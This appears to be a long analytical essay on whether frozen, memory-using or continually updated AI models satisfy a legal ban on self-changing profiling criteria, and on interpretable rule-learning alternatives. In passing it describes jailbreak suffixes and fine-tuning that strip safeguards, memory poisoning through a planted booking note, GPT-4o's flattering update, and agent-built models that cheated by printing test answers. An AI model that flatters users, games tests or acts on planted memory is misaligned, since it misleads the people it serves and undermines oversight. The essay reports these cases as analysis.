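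There is also a mathematical argument. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied simplified versions of the networks behind language models and found that reading examples can have the same effect as training on them. Suppose a points score multiplies each feature in a list x by a weight in a list w and adds up the results, and all the weights start at zero. One training step on past cases xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ sets the weights to

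w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the size of the step. The score for a new traveller x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side is a sum of past outcomes, each multiplied by how similar its case is to the new one, and it does not include the weights. An attention layer, the part of the network that lets one piece of text draw on others, can calculate this sum directly from examples in the prompt.

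For example, let the features be cash payment and late booking, and let η be 0.5. One past traveller had both features and was a smuggler (+1), and another only booked late and was innocent (−1). Training gives cash a weight of 0.5 and late booking a weight of 0, so a new traveller who only paid cash scores 0.5. The attention layer computes a similarity of 1 with the smuggler and 0 with the innocent traveller, and also gives a score of 0.5. This example shows that a legal line between changing weights and changing examples can separate two systems that give identical results, but it does not prove that real language models, which are far more complicated, learn in the same way.

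The argument that a model with frozen weights applies fixed criteria starts from the fact that every system's result depends on its input. If the weights are frozen, the same complete text always produces the same scores, so one can describe the whole prompt as input to a fixed procedure. The model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, and the unit can store the text and rerun the model a year later for a judge.

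However, this argument would also permit criteria that change automatically. An official could write the rule "flag anyone on a route where more than 5% of last month's searches found drugs". The rule's wording would stay the same, but the list of suspicious routes would change every month without anyone deciding to change it. Calling that list an input would let a unit avoid the ban by moving its criteria into a data file.

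A better test is whether one traveller's case can affect how the system judges the next. If the software starts each assessment with the same approved prompt and examples, and keeps nothing from the case afterwards, the system is as fixed as any frozen model. If it adds notes from earlier cases to its memory, it changes its own criteria while in use. The ban applies to systems "capable of" such changes, so a unit would probably have to switch the memory off, not just promise not to rely on it.

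Stored experience can greatly change a frozen model's behaviour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) whose weights stay fixed but which learn from feedback after deployment. In one block of 23 difficult tasks, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without stored experience and 22 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13 to 19, but did worse with stored experience on two of the tasks.

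Memory is also easier to attack than training data. A smuggler could use the free-text remarks in a booking record to plant a false lesson, such as a note that officers have cleared a certain travel agency. If the software saves the note, that one booking could influence many later decisions.

A model's memory is easier to review than its weights because it is text. An officer could read and approve each proposed note before it takes effect, which would make the note a reviewed update. Reading a note doesn't reveal how the model will apply it, so the unit would still have to test the model on old bookings with the note added.

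### Weights that change after release

*Continual learning* usually means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge or skills after its release. When the weights themselves change without review, paragraph 194 clearly applies. Gerards writes in Verfassungsblog that the CJEU likened training to taking a snapshot, and adds that an algorithm that cannot adapt to new data would quickly lose its relevance. Frontier models have the same problem, because they lack most information about events after their training data ends unless someone supplies it in the prompt.

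General assistants still appear to deal with this mostly through search tools, memory and new versions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) criticizes researchers for largely treating continual learning as a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting. It distinguishes new subject areas from facts that go out of date. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's recent outputs, worked best for updated facts but was sensitive to errors in the scores. Other kinds of change needed different treatment, and outside aids were sometimes enough.

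Some narrower products already come close to continual learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company behind the programming tool Cursor trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The training rewarded suggestions that programmers accepted and penalised those they rejected. The company needed only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. That leaves little time for a person to examine each version, but a bad suggestion only briefly annoys a programmer.

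*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to change a model without changing its published file. Developers often shrink a model by rounding its weights to a few permitted values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight stored as 0.3 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. The method trains small shifts that stay inside this range, so the model might run with 0.33, which still rounds to 0.3. The shifts are stored in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model exactly.

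On several published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. When the researchers made six updates in a row without precautions, the model kept only 19% of what it had learned in the first update. Repeating some earlier material during each update raised this to 85%. But one larger model's ability to learn something new roughly halved over six updates, and the score on a test of common-sense reasoning fell by 13.7 points over one full cycle.

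According to Liu and colleagues, the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, because the benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact file. Their method changes the model's behaviour without changing that file, and they say that the original tests do not certify the updated model. A regulator who identified models by their published files would miss the change. A rule against unreviewed change should therefore cover everything that runs, including added weights, prompts and memory.

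### Costs of freezing and of changing

A frozen frontier model keeps its weaknesses as well as its abilities. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Strings developed on openly available models also worked on some commercial ones. A developer can add filters around a frozen model, but the weakness remains until someone changes the weights, and it is permanent in copies that others have already downloaded.

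But changing the weights can make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, presumably because people tend to reward answers that please them. Like the benefits model that learned from its own checks, GPT-4o had in effect learned from reactions to its own answers.

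OpenAI reviewed this update before releasing it. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and its release checks did not include a test for flattery. Human approval therefore did not prevent the harm. Staff first reduced the problem by editing the system prompt, then limited the harm further by restoring the previous version over about 24 hours. A system that updated itself continuously could be restored this way only if somebody had saved a good earlier version and could tell which one it was.

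Small changes can also undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards of the models they tested, but to a lesser extent. An update that improves a model's knowledge of tax law could therefore make it more willing to help with a crime.

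Safety test results apply only to the version tested. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 dangerous requests, its developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 for requests of that kind, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. After an update, the developer has no basis for that confidence until someone repeats the test. A computer could run all 3,000 requests every night, so retesting a changing model is practical, but automatic tests measure only the failures people have thought of. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI was not measuring flattery.

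The case for freezing is stronger for frontier models than for a hospital's bed forecast, because a hospital soon learns whether its forecast was right, while a general assistant does thousands of different things and nobody records the right answer for most of them. Freezing models between reviewed versions seems the sensible default, with search tools and approved prompts supplying new facts. A permanent freeze would be much harder to defend, because it would also preserve every known flaw.

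### No readable substitute

No model designed to be interpretable comes close to frontier models in conversation, programming or reasoning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes neural networks' strength on language and images to the same dense connections that make them hard to interpret. A law that strictly required interpretable models would therefore effectively ban frontier models wherever it applied.

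Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, offers a partial substitute. One obstacle is *superposition*, in which a single artificial neuron helps to represent several unrelated concepts, so researchers can rarely point to one place where a network stores a criterion. Their methods can detect or alter particular behaviours but cannot yet give a judge a complete account of why a model flagged someone. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute found in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that this text is becoming a weaker guide to what the models do.

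### Letting a model propose the criteria

An agency can also use a frontier model to write the criteria but not to decide cases. The model proposes rules or computer code, people test and approve them, and the agency applies them to each case without further changes. On most readings of paragraph 194, these criteria are pre-determined, even though a black-box model suggested them.

When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident in 2026, its staff used AI agents to help design simple text-matching patterns, then used those patterns to sort the messages. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) cites this as a case where having the agents sort the messages themselves would have been undesirable, because METR found that the agents described other agents' conduct too charitably.

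Kumar and colleagues built a program that writes a whole set of rules in this way. It shows a language model up to 100 past cases and asks for one rule, such as "paid cash and booked within two days". It then checks the rule on all the training cases. If the rule covers real cases with a combined importance of p and other cases with a combined importance of q, the rule earns about

½ ln(p/q)

points. With p at 0.30 and q at 0.05, that is 0.9 points. The program then makes the real cases that the rule caught less important and the cases it wrongly flagged more important, so the next sample concentrates on what the rules still get wrong. The final classifier adds up the points of all the rules that apply to a person, starting from a negative number. It doesn't use the language model at all.

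On seven tables of data, including one about whether defendants reoffend, the rules had an average error of 22.5% with 1,200 training cases, compared with 23.4% for an older rule-learning program given the same samples. The older program did better when it had plenty of data and could search all of it. With 2,000 cases, its error was 21.3%, compared with 22.2% for a version of the new method that could also check its rules against all the cases. The typical result had about 5 to 14 rules, few enough for a committee to read.

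The language model's advantage seems to come partly from prior knowledge of the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless labels, the average error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The model's prior knowledge could include stereotypes, so a passenger unit could run the same experiment, for instance by hiding country names, and closely examine any rule that the model proposes only when the names are included.

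*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) gave the language model even less power. The model sees only summary statistics and suggests yes-or-no rules for a medical checklist. Ordinary software then discards rules that predict poorly or largely repeat others. Each remaining rule is worth one point. In a checklist for cystic fibrosis, a patient with two points is rated high risk. One rule is lung function at or below 50% of the expected value and another is lung function at or below 30%, so anyone who meets the second also meets the first and gets two points.

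Across eight prediction tasks, these checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for decision trees, 0.62 for an earlier method of building checklists, and 0.59 for a language model that wrote a checklist without the data checks. Guessing would score 0.5, so the checks and their feedback more than doubled the checklists' lead over guessing. Eighteen clinicians compared the checklists with the output of another scoring method, assuming equal accuracy, and preferred to use the checklists in 81% of comparisons.

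Which model proposes the rules also matters. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a medical rule as a short program and revised it in small steps, keeping every version and the reason for each change. This clearly beat a standard rule learner with only ten training cases, but several conventional methods overtook it with thousands. On a depression task, GPT-5.5 produced the rules with the highest F1 score, 0.664. Those rules caught 90% of the people with depression but also wrongly flagged 81% of the others. Half the people in the test had depression, so flagging everybody would have scored 0.667. An official who approved the rules for their top score would have approved rules that barely distinguished people with depression from those without it.

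### How much of the gap this closes

None of these three studies compared its rules with a tabular foundation model, the most accurate kind of black box for tables, but two other groups did. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used a foundation model called TabPFN to find the combinations of features that matter most, then added four of them to an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model. The researchers ranked six models by their errors on a collection of small tables with numerical outcomes. The readable model's average rank of 2.26 was better than XGBoost's 3.30 but worse than TabPFN's 1.63. All the tables had fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features, and ranks do not show how large the differences in error were.

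Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, report an even smaller gap. They had coding agents invent hundreds of new model types and tested them on 65 tables. On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, TabPFN had an average rank of 0.16 and one of the new models 0.19, while the most readable conventional models ranked between 0.60 and 0.82. To measure readability, they gave a language model a printed description of each model and asked it, for example, what the model would predict for a given case. The new model passed 71% of these tests and TabPFN 17%.

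However, the printed description of that new model is a simplified equation, while a more precise calculation makes the predictions. A judge who read the equation would be reading a post-hoc explanation. Some of the other models cheated by printing the answers to the test questions, which the researchers discovered by using questions the agents had not seen. An agency that lets a model propose criteria should likewise test them on cases the model never had access to, and check that the text people approve matches the code that runs.

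A calculation from the results of Eisenberg and colleagues shows that fixing the criteria beforehand can greatly reduce accuracy. In their tests, an explainable boosting machine was about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, and their own method, which sets new weights for each case, closed about two-thirds of that gap. But on ten of the datasets, the weights shared by all cases, which an official could approve in advance, gave the right answer only 76% of the time on their own, compared with 90% when adjusted for each case.

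Eisenberg and colleagues also tried fitting 64 sets of weights in advance and blending them for each case. This was nearly as accurate, but for 44% of the real cases they examined, the blended weights were all zero. In those cases the explanation was blank, and the result depended only on which of the 64 sets the foundation model treated as relevant.

The most favourable evidence for a model that is both fixed and readable is therefore Jia and colleagues' result on small tables. It suggests that foundation models can help readable models outperform boosted trees, but not that they close the whole gap.

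The hybrid route also works only when the facts fit into a table. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which uses model-written code to choose start-ups for investors, notes that its rules cannot interpret job descriptions. An agency could have a language model read such text and fill in the table, but the model's reading would then determine whom the fixed rule flags.

Fixed code can also extract simple facts from text. Kumar and colleagues had a small language model write programs to find values such as blood test results in doctors' notes. The programs had an F1 score of 0.937, compared with 0.953 for patterns that the researchers wrote with the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1. A person can inspect such a program line by line, and it gives the same answer every time it reads the same text. Such a program could find the departure date in a traveller's email, but it could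 not judge whether the reason given for the trip was plausible.
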